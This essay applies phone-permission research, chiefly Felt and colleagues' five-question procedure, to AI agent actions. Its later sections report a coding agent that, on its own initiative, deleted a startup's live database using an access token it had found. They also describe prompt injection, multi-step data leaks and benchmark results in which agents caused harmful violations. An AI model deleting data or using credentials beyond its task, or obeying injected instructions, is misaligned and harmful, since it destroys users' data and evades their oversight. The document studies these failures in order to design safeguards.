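The slides for the talk give a slightly different version of the procedure, which starts from 76 permissions and leaves out the question about whether the user can alter the action. It assigns 60% of permissions to automatic grants, 21% to trusted UI, 11% to dialogs and 7% to install-time warnings. In both versions, about four-fifths of permissions need no interruption, so that result seems fairly stable. The share that needs a dialog is less stable and depends on how one draws up the list.

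All these figures are the researchers' own judgements. Users supplied the severity ratings, but nobody outside the group sorted the same permissions to check the results, and the paper gives the totals without listing each assignment. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), which shares two authors with the 2012 paper, later listed 12 Android permissions that corresponded to the dialog group. They include reading the phone's location, browser history, call log and text messages, as well as seeing nearby Wi-Fi networks and using the internet while roaming.

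Sending text messages is also on that list, although the 2012 paper uses it to illustrate trusted UI. This may be because the listed Android permission lets an app send messages without the platform's send screen, and the dialog is meant for apps that bypass that screen. Two designers could follow the same five questions and disagree about this permission if they had different uses in mind.

The percentages also count each permission once, however often apps use it. If most apps request location and almost none request the ability to wipe a phone, the mechanism for location will affect a user's experience much more than the mechanism for wiping. Later field studies measured how often apps use their permissions.

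### A check on 20 iPhone apps

Felt and colleagues roughly estimated that experience by testing the 20 most popular free iPhone apps by hand and matching the apps' behavior to the list of 83. Under the new procedure, five of the apps would show one confirmation dialog each and the other 15 would show none, an average of 0.25 per app. iOS already showed all five of these dialogs. Users would see fewer dialogs than on iOS because the procedure automatically grants permission to send notifications.

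The average app would contain 0.60 pieces of trusted UI, with a total of 12 across the sample and a maximum of three in one app. Most apps would need no changes because they already used components like Apple's photo chooser. Three similar apps would have to replace their own camera buttons and contact choosers with trusted ones, and let the platform display their photo filters.

For comparison, Wijesekera and colleagues cite an average of four permission requests when a user installed an Android app. A drop from four to a quarter would be large, but the figures come from different platforms and apps. Developers had built the iPhone apps to work within Apple's rules, so it isn't surprising that most fitted a procedure that borrows several of Apple's mechanisms. A sample of Android apps, which could do more in the background, would have been a harder test.

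Felt and colleagues call this a preliminary evaluation and say the results suggest their approach "could plausibly provide a workable basis" for asking permission without causing habituation. The count supports the claim that people would see fewer prompts, but it can't show that they would read the remaining ones, because no users took part. Felt and colleagues call for a full usability study of a platform built this way. When someone at the workshop asked how researchers could evaluate such proposals, Felt answered, according to USENIX, that they could build prototypes and try them in small pilot studies or focus groups.

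### Difficulties with the camera

The questions are simple, but acting on the answers can require redesigning part of the platform. Felt and colleagues chose an embedded button for granting permission to take still photos, since people normally press something when they want a picture. They then found three kinds of real camera apps that would not work with earlier designs for trusted camera controls.

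Augmented reality apps draw over the camera's view or don't show it at all, so they can't use a preview screen that the platform controls and keeps fully visible. A cycling app may take photos at regular intervals during a ride, without the user pressing a button. An app that previews a photo in sepia needs the live image before the user decides to take the picture, but an embedded button would provide the image only afterwards.

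Felt and colleagues proposed workarounds for some of these problems. The cycling app would have to use the trusted button for recording video, and a notification would flash until the app had finished taking photos. For filters, the platform would offer an optional preview screen and apply the effects on the app's behalf. But the cyclist would give the app access to continuous video when it needs only occasional photos, and developers could preview only the effects that the platform can draw.

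Other permissions would need similar work. If a single programming interface controls Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and other settings, the platform has to use the same mechanism for all of them. Splitting the interface would let each setting have its own. This is easier on a new platform than on one with thousands of existing apps, which may be why Felt and colleagues addressed their advice to designers of new platforms.

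### Why developers should not get a choice

Despite these difficulties, Felt and colleagues advise platforms against offering trusted UI for ordinary cases alongside a broader permission for apps that need more. Android already gave developers two ways to send a text message. An app could pass the message to a screen that the platform controlled, or it could request a permission at installation and send messages itself. Developers often chose the permission even when their apps did not need it, perhaps because they wanted to design their own screens or did not know about the alternative.

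If enough developers choose the permission over trusted UI, users see more warnings and the platform loses the benefit of building the trusted UI. Felt and colleagues recommend a single mechanism for each permission wherever possible. If a platform must offer two, it should discourage developers from using the worse one.

Roesner and colleagues suggest several ways to discourage apps from requesting permanent access. A platform could ask users for extra confirmation when an app requests it, or review such apps for longer. It could also make its own buttons more appealing to developers. Of the screen elements they examined in the 100 Android apps, 73% differed from a standard design only in colour or size, so a little customisation would satisfy most developers. If a platform allowed none, developers might request permanent access just to control how their apps look.

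Google has since used its control of the Play store to discourage broad access to photos. Android 13 introduced a photo picker, but apps could still request permission to read all the user's images and videos. In October 2023, Google announced a policy that lets apps for Android 13 or later request this permission only if a system picker isn't sufficient for their core functions. The Android Developers Blog (2025) gives photo managers and galleries as typical exceptions. All developers have had to comply since 28 May 2025, and Google can remove apps that don't. A rule like this would be much harder to enforce on a platform without app review, the kind Felt and colleagues had in mind, because someone has to judge whether each app needs the broader permission.

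## What field studies of phones showed

The 2012 procedure counted each permission once per app, but an app can use the same permission thousands of times a day, often while the phone is in its owner's pocket. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues measured how often apps used permissions and asked phone owners which uses they would have stopped.

### A week of permission requests

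The researchers modified Android to record every request for a permission-protected resource. In October 2014, they recruited people through Craigslist. They described the project as a study of how people interact with their smartphones and did not mention privacy. For one week, 36 people used the modified phones instead of their own.

The phones recorded 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% happened out of sight. The screen was off for 60% of all requests, and most of the other hidden ones came from background services that gave no sign of running. Many of these hidden requests were routine. The most common, which apps made about once every three seconds, only checked whether the phone had a network connection.

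The 12 permissions that matched the 2012 procedure's confirmation dialogs are more relevant. Some requests for them revealed nothing sensitive, for instance when an app only checked whether Wi-Fi was on. The daily averages per person were:

| Resource or action | Requests | Requests that exposed data or sent a text | Of these, out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,960 | 4,639 | 3,881 |
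| Reading text messages | 611 | 450 | 72 |
| Sending text messages | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Browser history | 19 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 11,598 | 5,111 | 3,956 |

Wijesekera and colleagues give the overall rate as 213 requests an hour, or roughly one every 20 seconds, but their daily counts imply that this rate covers only requests that exposed data or sent a text. A platform that showed a dialog for every request would show about 480 an hour. A phone would be unusable with dialogs at either rate. The 2012 check on iPhone apps had predicted only one dialog for every four apps, but it counted each dialog once, no matter how often the app then used the permission.

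Location accounted for 91% of the requests that exposed data or sent a text. Apps sent only eight texts a day, nearly all while the user could tell that the app was running, so a platform could ask about each text, but it could not ask about each location request. The five questions in the 2012 procedure do not cover how often apps perform an action, although frequency can determine whether a dialog is practical.

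### What people wanted to block

The researchers had wanted to question participants at the moment of each request, but worried that this would reveal that the study was about security and change how people behaved. Instead, the phones took screenshots at random when apps used one of the 12 permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their own screenshots in the laboratory, said what they had been doing and guessed what the app had accessed. They then learned the answer from the survey and reported whether they had expected it and whether they would have prevented it if given the choice.

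Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests they saw in screenshots (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For 53% of the requests they would have blocked, they thought the request had nothing to do with what the app was for. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. For about a third, they considered the data too personal to share, whether or not the app needed it. When they would have allowed a request, the most common reason (71%) was that the app needed the data to work, such as a weather app that used their location.

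People would also have blocked more requests from apps in the background (43%) than from apps on the screen (29%). They were worse at guessing what background apps had accessed, getting 29% right compared with 44% for visible apps. Random guessing among the five options would have got 20% right.

Participants answered after the fact, so saying they would have blocked a request could not break an app. Some may also have been wrong about what an app needed. The 35% figure is therefore better evidence that people object to many requests than of how many they would refuse in daily use.

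### Contextual integrity

Wijesekera and colleagues interpret the results using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, patients expect a doctor to share their test results with a specialist but not with their employer. Labelling the results "sensitive" is therefore not enough to determine whether sharing them is acceptable. That also depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

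A phone permission specifies a type of data and the app that may have it, but not the occasion or the purpose. One participant was happy for an app to read her location because it selected the closest stop and saved her from scrolling through a list, but the same permission would also let the app record where she slept.

The researchers fitted statistical models to the answers to see what predicted a decision to block. For requests made while the screen was on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission did not improve it. This result looks like a serious objection to any procedure that assigns one mechanism to each permission.

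This objection is weaker than it seems. All the requests were for permissions that the 2012 group considered serious enough for a dialog, so the model can't show that people would treat requests for vibration like requests for text messages. Apps also differ in what they request, so knowing the app reveals something about the permission.

Participants differed widely in how much they would block, but their scores on two standard privacy questionnaires did not predict who would block more. Scores on the same questionnaires had predicted ratings in the survey on wearable devices. The field study may have missed a modest relationship because it had only 36 participants. It is also possible that general attitudes affect how people rate imagined harms more than how they judge a particular app they use.

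The study measured expectations, which are only a rough guide to norms. Participants were more likely to block requests they had not expected, but the correlation was moderate (−0.39). People can expect an app to track them and still think it shouldn't. A platform that treated every expected use as acceptable could end up accepting a practice just because it was common.

### Tracing data that leaves unseen

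Thompson and colleagues showed that when a phone automatically lets an app make it vibrate, naming the app helps people trace the vibration. But a vibration gives the phone's owner a reason to look for the cause, while an app reading their location gives them no such reason.

Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS receiver. In the field study, the icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests, because apps nearly always used other sources, such as mobile phone masts, nearby Wi-Fi networks or a position already stored on the phone. Anyone who relied on the icon would have badly underestimated how often apps located them. A location indicator therefore has to cover every way an app can get the phone's location.

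Even a complete indicator would appear too late to prevent a disclosure. Wijesekera and colleagues note that attribution is most useful for actions people can reverse, and nobody can take back a location an app has sent to its server. This supports the 2012 group's decision to limit automatic grants to reversible or merely annoying actions.

### Whether a click counts as permission

Trusted UI rests on the assumption that pressing a button for something also gives permission for it. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* (Micinski, Votipka and colleagues, 2017) tested part of this assumption with 961 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a slideshow of someone using an invented app, either a coffee-shop finder or a fitness tracker. They then said whether they thought the app would access the microphone, contacts or location immediately afterwards.

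When the slideshow included someone pressing a clearly labeled button, 90% of participants thought the app would definitely or probably access the resource. This fell to 72% when the app accessed it in the background but displayed a notification, and to 25% when there was no sign of access. Micinski and colleagues conclude that a button press can replace a dialog. Someone who has just pressed "Import Contacts" may be confused if the phone then asks for permission to access their contacts, and the extra dialog adds to habituation.

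The experiment tested what people expect, which can differ from what they agree to. The labels were also always accurate. The results therefore support buttons whose labels the platform controls, as in the 2012 proposal. They provide little evidence about buttons that an app draws itself, since an app could put a harmless label on a button that uploads the user's contacts.

The researchers also ran 150 popular Android apps and recorded what happened on the screen before each use of a sensitive resource. Apps almost always used the microphone, camera, calendar and stored media after a related user action, or on a screen devoted to that purpose. They used contacts, text messages and location sometimes after a user action and sometimes without one. These results agree with the earlier count by Roesner and colleagues.

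When apps use a resource both after a tap and in the background, Micinski and colleagues recommend authorising the background use separately. This conflicts with the 2012 advice to have one mechanism per permission, which was meant to keep developers from choosing a broader option. A platform could make that choice less likely by having the two grants cover different uses, so that permission to read the location after a tap never extends to the background.

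Participants then watched a second slideshow with the same app, which tested whether they would apply what they had seen to later use. Those who had seen someone press a button in the first slideshow were no more likely to expect the app to access the resource in the background later. For example, a person who taps "find shops near me" apparently does not conclude that the app will keep checking their location.

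Micinski and colleagues also varied when a permission dialog appeared. Compared with no dialog, showing one when the app opened multiplied the odds of a higher expectation rating in the second slideshow by 1.7. Showing it at the first use multiplied the odds by 1.4, which was not statistically significant. They therefore suggest that platforms might ask about background use when an app first opens. But the 95% confidence intervals (1.1 to 2.7 and 0.9 to 2.4) mostly overlap, so the experiment can't show that one time is better than the other.

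### When and why apps use data in the background

Apps use data in the background, sometimes to help the phone's owner and sometimes to help an advertiser. In *User Comfort with Android Background Resource Accesses in Different Contexts*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2018) tested how much this difference matters to people, again on Mechanical Turk. Their 2,198 participants read about Jane, a fictional woman who opens a dating or ride-sharing app at home, visits a coffee shop and opens the app again in a park. The researchers then told participants that the app had collected Jane's location, contacts or text messages in the background, and varied what triggered the collection and what the app did with the data.

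Participants cared about what the app used their data for. When the app used the data to personalise its features, 44% were comfortable if the data stayed on the phone and 42% if it went to the company's own server, which is not a significant difference. Only 25% were comfortable when the data went to another company for analytics or advertising. With no stated reason, 33% were comfortable.

People's comfort also depended on what triggered the data collection. Most were comfortable only when Jane had pressed a related button. They were less comfortable when the app collected the data after an unrelated tap or fetched it before she needed it. They were least comfortable when the app collected the data whenever something changed, such as her location, even if she was not using the app, and only 24% accepted this.

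The type of data had a larger effect than the trigger or the purpose. Other things being equal, the odds of a higher comfort rating for text messages were 0.12 times those for location, while no trigger or purpose lowered the odds below 0.34 times the baseline. This fits poorly with the field study, in which the type of permission did not improve the best model for requests made while the screen was on. The results may differ because Votipka and colleagues could change the data while keeping the app and the story the same, whereas real apps request different data for different reasons. Their result suggests that rating the severity of each permission is still a sensible place to start, provided the platform also considers context.

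Platforms can act on these preferences more easily for timing than for purpose. Android can detect whether an app is on the screen, but only the developer knows what the data is for. Both Android and iOS let developers state a reason, though few do. When Votipka and colleagues gave no reason, 76% of participants guessed that the app was personalising its features and 24% mentioned advertising, so people may approve requests because they assume too benign a purpose. The researchers suggest that platforms make developers choose from a fixed list of reasons, or display "may be used for advertising" when a developer gives none. This would depend on developers telling the truth, or on the threat of a fraud charge if they lied.

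### Predicting the user's answer

If the right answer depends on context, and apps make requests every few seconds, a phone could try to predict its owner's answer and ask only when the prediction is uncertain. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) built such a system into Android and obtained usable data from 37 people who each used it for a week.

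The system used a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into groups, here "allow" and "deny". It started with a general model based on the decisions of 131 people in an earlier study. Each new user then answered 12 prompts, mostly about the requests their apps made most often, to teach it their preferences. After that, it decided by itself unless its confidence was low, in which case it asked the user. It based its decisions on the type of permission, whether the app was visible, and how often the user had denied similar requests from the same app or while the same app was on the screen.

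Denying a request can make an app crash, and people who expect crashes may approve everything, so the system gave apps fake data where it could. For example, an app that was refused the microphone received a recording of whale song. An app that was refused access to the user's existing contacts could still save new contacts and read those back.

The researchers compared the classifier with Android's rule, which shows a dialog the first time an app tries to use a sensitive permission and applies the answer to every later use. During the week, they asked participants about further requests and checked how often each method would have matched their answers. Reusing the first answer was right 80% of the time for the median participant. The classifier on the phones was right 90% of the time, which halved the errors. A version that the researchers ran afterwards on the collected answers was right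 95% of the time. The paper's headline figure, a 75% reduction in errors, comes from that later version. The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions to how the phones prepared the training data and expect that an update could close it.

Accuracy overstates how well these systems predicted people's decisions. Participants allowed 76% of the requests they were asked about, so a system that approved everything would have matched about three-quarters of their answers. The F-score for denials, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a system's denials that were correct with the share of the user's denials that it predicted. It was 0.45 for reusing the first answer, 0.50 for the classifier on the phones and 0.51 for the later version. The F-score for approvals rose more, from 0.73 to 0.83 and then 0.89. So the classifier mostly became better at recognising what people would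 allow, and most of its remaining errors on the phones were approvals of requests that the user would have refused.

The classifier slightly reduced the number of prompts. Most participants saw only the 12 training prompts, compared with a median of 15 under Android's rule. Low classifier confidence led to extra prompts for only four people, who saw one each.

The interviews suggest another reason why first answers predict later ones poorly. About 31% of participants did not know that their answer to an Android dialog would apply to all later uses. Most of them thought it lasted for a single request or a limited time. Some may therefore have been deciding about a shorter period than their answer covered, and clearer wording might fix part of that without any machine learning.

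Participants in this study denied 24% of requests, a rate 60% lower than in the group's previous study, which had only asked people what they would do. This is another reason to treat the 35% figure from the 2014 fieldwork as an overestimate of what people would block in practice.

The phones also had a screen that listed recent decisions and let people change them, much like the auditing that the 2012 group wanted to combine with automatic grants. In the exit interviews, all but two participants managed to set an app to access their location only while they were using the app. But only 15 of the 37 had opened the screen during the week. When an app crashed, most people restarted it and then restarted the phone, and few thought to check whether a denied permission was the cause. People could use the controls once someone pointed them out, but that is little help for an audit system that depends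 on users investigating problems themselves.

### Android's dialogs at first use

In 2015, Android 6.0 replaced the installation list for "dangerous" permissions with dialogs at first use. Android still grants many other permissions automatically. The change partly follows the 2012 recommendations by Felt and colleagues, since people see fewer requests and see them while using the app. But Android uses dialogs for the camera and microphone, for which Felt and colleagues preferred buttons drawn by the platform.

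In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, a 2017 study that questioned users as they made their decisions, participants accepted 84% of permission requests. They refused 23% of microphone requests but only 10% of calendar requests. They said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted, so they may have granted about one in ten reluctantly.

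As with the Windows prompts, a high acceptance rate does not show whether people are paying attention, but the reasons Android users gave for their decisions are more informative. Many based their decisions on whether they expected the app to need the permission. A common reason for refusing was that they could change the setting later, which the old installation list did not allow.

The refusal rate in the classifier study is higher, at 24%, but the researchers chose when to ask, and about a third of their prompts concerned apps that were not visible. Android's rule rarely gives people a chance to object to what these apps do, because they have usually already answered the only dialog they will see. The higher rate therefore does not show that people became more cautious between the two studies.

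Android sorts permissions into groups, and the group for text messages includes both reading and sending them. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examines how these groups let an app's access grow silently after the first grant, and calls the resulting gap between what people think they approved and what the app can do "capability drift". Asking for permission at the moment of use helps people understand the request only if the grant is limited to something like that use.

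In a 2026 study, Sven Bugiel and colleagues interviewed 19 Android users in the United States and found that choices about permissions take shape well before the permission dialog appears, while people search for, compare and install apps. The type of app and other people's trust in it affected what users later allowed. The sample is small, but the finding helps explain why the same request can seem reasonable from one app and suspicious from another before anyone has read the dialog.

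### Chromium's advice against new prompts

Web browsers face the same problem whenever they let websites do something new, such as connect to a Bluetooth device. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, summarises its advice to designers of such features in the title of its guidance, *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*.

Chromium gives several reasons why prompts fail. Websites decide when to show them and often do so as soon as a page loads, before the visitor knows what they are for. Features other than the four most common (camera, microphone, location and notifications) are often too technical to explain in a small box. Sites can also mislead people about a prompt, for example by telling them to click "allow" to prove they are not a robot.

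The alternatives closely resemble trusted UI. When a site tries to connect to a Bluetooth device, the browser shows a list and the user picks one. People have to choose a device anyway, so this step does not annoy them. A similar picker can solve a problem with fonts. The list of fonts on a computer can help a site recognise that computer later, a practice called fingerprinting. If the browser draws the font menu and sends the site only the user's choice, the site never receives the rest of the list.

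Chromium also recommends buttons that the browser places inside a web page, with fixed text such as "Use microphone" and rules about size and contrast. Unlike in the 2012 proposal, clicking one of these buttons can open an ordinary prompt. The click gives the browser better evidence that the user wants the feature, and the prompt then lets the user confirm it.

The largest difference from 2012 is in which permissions should get a prompt. Felt and colleagues reserved interruptions for severe risks that less demanding mechanisms couldn't handle. Chromium considers prompts suitable when people can judge whether a feature is useful to them, easily imagine how a site might abuse it, and see that it is in use. A risk can be severe and still fail these tests. If designers can't explain a feature or its dangers, Chromium advises them to reconsider the feature itself, since a prompt would only pass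 the problem on to the user. That advice would apply to the motion sensors that can reveal a PIN, because few people would know what they were being asked to risk.

Chromium bases some of this guidance on its own interviews and other research but gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what browser designers now believe than of how well the alternatives work. The guidance differs from the 2012 procedure, which granted notifications automatically because unwanted ones are merely annoying. Chromium considers notifications suitable for a prompt, partly because people know how annoying they can be. Felt and colleagues had allowed for an exception when many developers have a motive to abuse a permission, which may apply here because almost any website can gain from bringing its visitors back.

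## Applying the five questions to agent actions

Felt and colleagues wrote their five questions for phone apps, so applying them to AI agents is an argument by analogy. The answers in the table are judgements, not findings, and another designer might dispute several of them. They assume an agent that works for one person and can reach that person's files, email and accounts. A dash means that an earlier answer already determines the mechanism.

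| Action | 1. Easy to undo? | 2. Just an annoyance if abused? | 3. User initiated? | 4. Can the user alter it? | 5. Must it work without immediate approval? | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project file | Unclear | Yes, for ordinary files | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Editing a file under version control | Yes | – | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Drafting an email | Yes | – | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
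| Sending the email | No | No | Unclear | Yes | – | Trusted UI |
| Deleting a live database | No, unless the host keeps a copy | No | No, if the agent chose it | No | No | Confirmation dialog |
| Running an arbitrary shell command | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No single answer |
| Paying invoices overnight | No | No | Unclear | No, the user is asleep | Yes | Install-time warning |

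Drafting an email is the easiest action to reverse, because the user can delete the draft. Version control software keeps earlier copies of files, so the user can also reverse an edit if someone saved the latest work before the agent changed it. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo on the user's computer, but if the agent passes the contents to someone else, nobody can take them back. This risk is minor for most program code but serious for a file of passwords.

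Whether the user initiated an email depends on the request. A user who says "send Maria the figures" has asked for one, while a user who says "sort out Thursday's meeting" may not have. The platform uses trusted UI either way, because question 4 also leads to it when the user can edit the message before it goes. For the database, the mechanism depends on who initiated the deletion. If the user asked for it, question 3 leads to a delete button drawn by the platform. If the agent decided on it, the platform shows a dialog, because there is nothing to edit and no hurry.

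The user set up the invoice job but did not choose each payment, and is not awake to correct one. The questions therefore lead to the equivalent of an install-time warning, in which the user authorises the payments in advance. The questions do not lead to any mechanism for the shell command. A shell accepts typed commands that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to erasing the disk, so none of the questions has a single answer.

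### One tool, many actions

A phone permission such as "send text messages" covers a fairly narrow kind of action, and the platform's designers know in advance what the permission allows. The risk of a shell command depends on its arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. A command that deletes temporary files may differ from one that deletes family photos only in the folder's name.

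*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. More than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, so a designer who picks one permission mechanism for the shell picks it for nearly half of their tool calls. If the designer judges the shell by its worst use, as a cautious designer would judge a phone permission, the user will see a dialog every time an agent lists the files in a folder.

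The full text of a command may not be enough to judge it. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that resetting a database is routine during development but can be catastrophic in production, where customers depend on it. To answer the first two questions, a platform would have to know which database the command will reach.

### The user sets the goal and the agent picks the steps

On a phone, a user initiates a request by pressing a button for it. With an agent, the user initiates the task, but the agent picks the steps, and the user may not foresee them. If starting the task counts as initiating every step, the answer to question 3 is always yes, and the question can't distinguish one step from another. If only the steps that the user named count, the answer is nearly always no. A designer could count a step as user-initiated when the task can't be done without it, but someone or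 something would then have to interpret the task, which was never necessary with a button press.

An accident in April 2026 shows how far an agent's step can be from its goal. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, found a mismatch between login credentials on a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of his employer Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. He writes that the agent was working from "an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift".

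According to the table, this deletion should have produced a dialog. It didn't, because the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried out any request with a valid token. A phone's operating system controls every app's access to the camera, but an agent may have several routes to the same resource, and a permission mechanism on one route doesn't restrict the others.

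A platform also cannot rely on the agent to raise doubtful cases. Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, although users pushed back against their results in almost 46% of turns.

### What undo depends on

Railway's customers could reverse a deletion for 48 hours if they made it on the company's website, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. The answer to question 1 therefore depended on which route the customer used. The backups did not help at first either. According to Jacobs, the newer ones were on the volume that the agent deleted, and PocketOS began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, which PocketOS could not do itself.

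*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. The last condition explains why a disclosure cannot be undone. People who read a public message still know what it said after someone deletes it.

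They also tested whether common undo methods work. Saving a copy of a file before an agent edited it, then restoring the copy, brought back the original every time. But if a colleague had changed another paragraph in the meantime, restoring the copy erased that change too. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but left the file unchanged when both edits touched the same line. In Git, the most widely used version control program, if a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place.

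Small differences in the environment also changed the outcome. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. When the page used a more elaborate text editor, all three browsers lost the text.

These small tests used invented files and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often undo fails in ordinary work. They are evidence against treating reversibility as a fixed property of a tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats it that way, arguing that a task's tools determine how much of the task is reversible and that this is known before the work begins. This is true of a settled payment, which is irreversible whatever happens next, but not of a file that other people are editing, because each later change makes the agent's edit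 harder to reverse safely.

### Harmless steps that combine into harm

The five questions cover one action at a time. *G-CARB* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note outside the organisation. In the table, the agent reads and edits files automatically. The user sees a preview of the email, but the note looks harmless and gives them no reason to connect it with the certificate.

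Phones have a version of this problem, because an app that steals data needs both the data and a way to send it. But an app's developer fixes its behaviour in advance, and a reviewer can examine the combination of permissions before anyone installs it. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes judging each pending action by the history of the session as well as by the action's content and destination. The same applies when several agents share the work, since one may read a phone number and another may write it into a calendar entry that other people can see.

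Waghmare and Sufi tried a simple rule of this kind on recorded runs of an agent. Once a session has read any data, every call that could send data out needs approval, unless the user has listed the destination as safe. The rule would have stopped all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval for changes but not for reads would have stopped 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the first rule led to only nine more approval requests than the second.

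All 11 additional catches came from treating the fetching of a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out. When the researchers treated page visits as ordinary reads, the advantage disappeared. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions. Still, they support changing the procedure to ask the five questions about an action together with what the agent has already read.

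### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Someone can also put instructions in a web page, email or program file, and an agent that reads it may follow them as though they came from its user. This is called prompt injection. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

A phone user who trusts an app's developer has some reason to trust what the app will do tomorrow. But an agent from a reputable company can start acting for a stranger halfway through a task if it reads text containing injected instructions. Its explanation for an action is then no help, because the injected text may have shaped that too. A platform that shows a preview or a dialog should therefore take the recipient and amount from the tool call, not from the agent's summary.

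Question 3 is the hardest to apply to agents. Roesner and colleagues' trusted buttons worked because an app could not fake a tap. Some agents operate a computer by moving the pointer and clicking, and their clicks can look like the user's to a website. A click on "send" therefore proves that the user wanted to send something only if the agent can't press the button.

*SABER* tests coding agents on three sources of danger: malicious instructions in project files, risky methods that the agent picks by itself, and warnings in the project that should make it stop. Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on 716 such tasks. The best model finished 31% of the tasks safely, and every model caused a harmful violation in more than 54%. These rates don't describe everyday work, because every task contained a trap and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The three dangers still apply, though, and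 two of them involve no attacker. Blocking prompt injection would not stop an agent that deletes too much because deleting is the quickest way to finish.

### Work done while nobody is watching

Felt and colleagues (2012) reserved install-time warnings for apps that must act when the owner can't respond. Such cases, like wiping a stolen handset, were unusual on phones but may be normal for agents, since much of their appeal is that they work while the user does something else. The more an agent works alone, the more of its severe actions depend on install-time warnings, the mechanism Felt and colleagues trusted least.

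Advance authorisation is also harder to judge for an agent than for an app. The owner of a stolen phone knows exactly what the security app will do, but someone who authorises an agent to pay invoices doesn't know which invoices will arrive, and one may be fake. Michael and Roesner criticise two proposed permission systems for assuming that one decision will fit all later circumstances.

Some of this is avoidable, because few invoices have to be paid overnight. The agent could prepare the payments overnight and leave a list for the user to check in the morning. The answer to question 5 would then be no, but question 4 would lead to trusted UI first, because the user could strike out a payment or correct an amount. Designers should therefore ask whether an action has to happen unattended or whether only the preparation does.

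When an action can't wait for the user's approval, the authorisation can at least be narrow. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a budget approved in advance for actions whose harm can be repaired at a known cost, though a payment to a fraudster would not qualify. A user might allow payments only to suppliers she has paid before, and only up to £500 each. Roesner and colleagues similarly propose letting a phone app send texts only in response to missed calls. Rules like these depend on users choosing sensible limits. Yan tested whether they do in an experiment where people set their own rules.

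### An illustration of the load

The 2012 estimates, 0.25 dialogs per iPhone app and 16% of permissions needing a dialog, count each permission only once. As a hypothetical example, if an agent that asks for permission per tool call made 200 calls an hour and 16% of them needed a dialog, its user would see 32 dialogs an hour, or about one every two minutes.

Records of real and simulated work suggest that the result is of the right order of magnitude, though there is no reason why a share of phone permissions should equal a share of agent calls. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used coding agents in their daily work. The average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 calls, or about 150 calls per hour of active work.

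Waghmare and Sufi replayed ordinary runs containing 8,761 calls. Asking the user to approve only high-severity actions would have interrupted 12% of those calls, and asking about every change would have interrupted 22%. At 150 calls an hour, that is 19 to 33 dialogs an hour. The runs came from simulated tasks with one older model, so a coding agent might need more or fewer.

The dialogs would also come in bursts. Half of the requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded involved two calls or fewer, while one in ten involved 30 or more. A user with a small request might never see a dialog, while a user with a large one might see five in a few minutes, all about the same task. A platform could show fewer dialogs by letting the user approve similar calls for the rest of the session. But the dialog would then authorise actions the user hasn't seen, so it would be a form of advance authorisation.

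### Making actions easier to undo

One way to address these difficulties is to change the actions so that they qualify for a better permission mechanism. Railway did this after the PocketOS deletion. According to its changelog for 1 May 2026, it now keeps volumes for 48 hours after they are deleted through its API, as it already did for those deleted on its website. *Parallax* (2026) generalizes the idea by having a system save, before any destructive action, the information needed to reverse it.

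The 2012 procedure would now automatically allow an agent to delete a live database with a 48-hour undo, because the deletion can be undone and a yes to question 1 ends the procedure. That result is wrong because customers would lose the service until someone noticed, which might take hours if the agent was working overnight. The muted phone ringer exposed the same fault in the order of the questions, but the harm was one missed call. The platform should grant an agent's action automatically only if it is easy to undo and does little damage before anyone undoes it.

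Undo also works only within the system that provides it. *Parallax* accepts that emails and calls to outside services may be impossible to undo, and recommends requiring human approval for irreversible external actions. A short delay can help with some of these. For example, a platform could hold outgoing email for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it, but this doesn't help if the user is asleep. So undo works best for files and databases, which makes it useful for coding agents, but it is much less useful for agents that negotiate, buy or publish.

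### Previews that the user can edit

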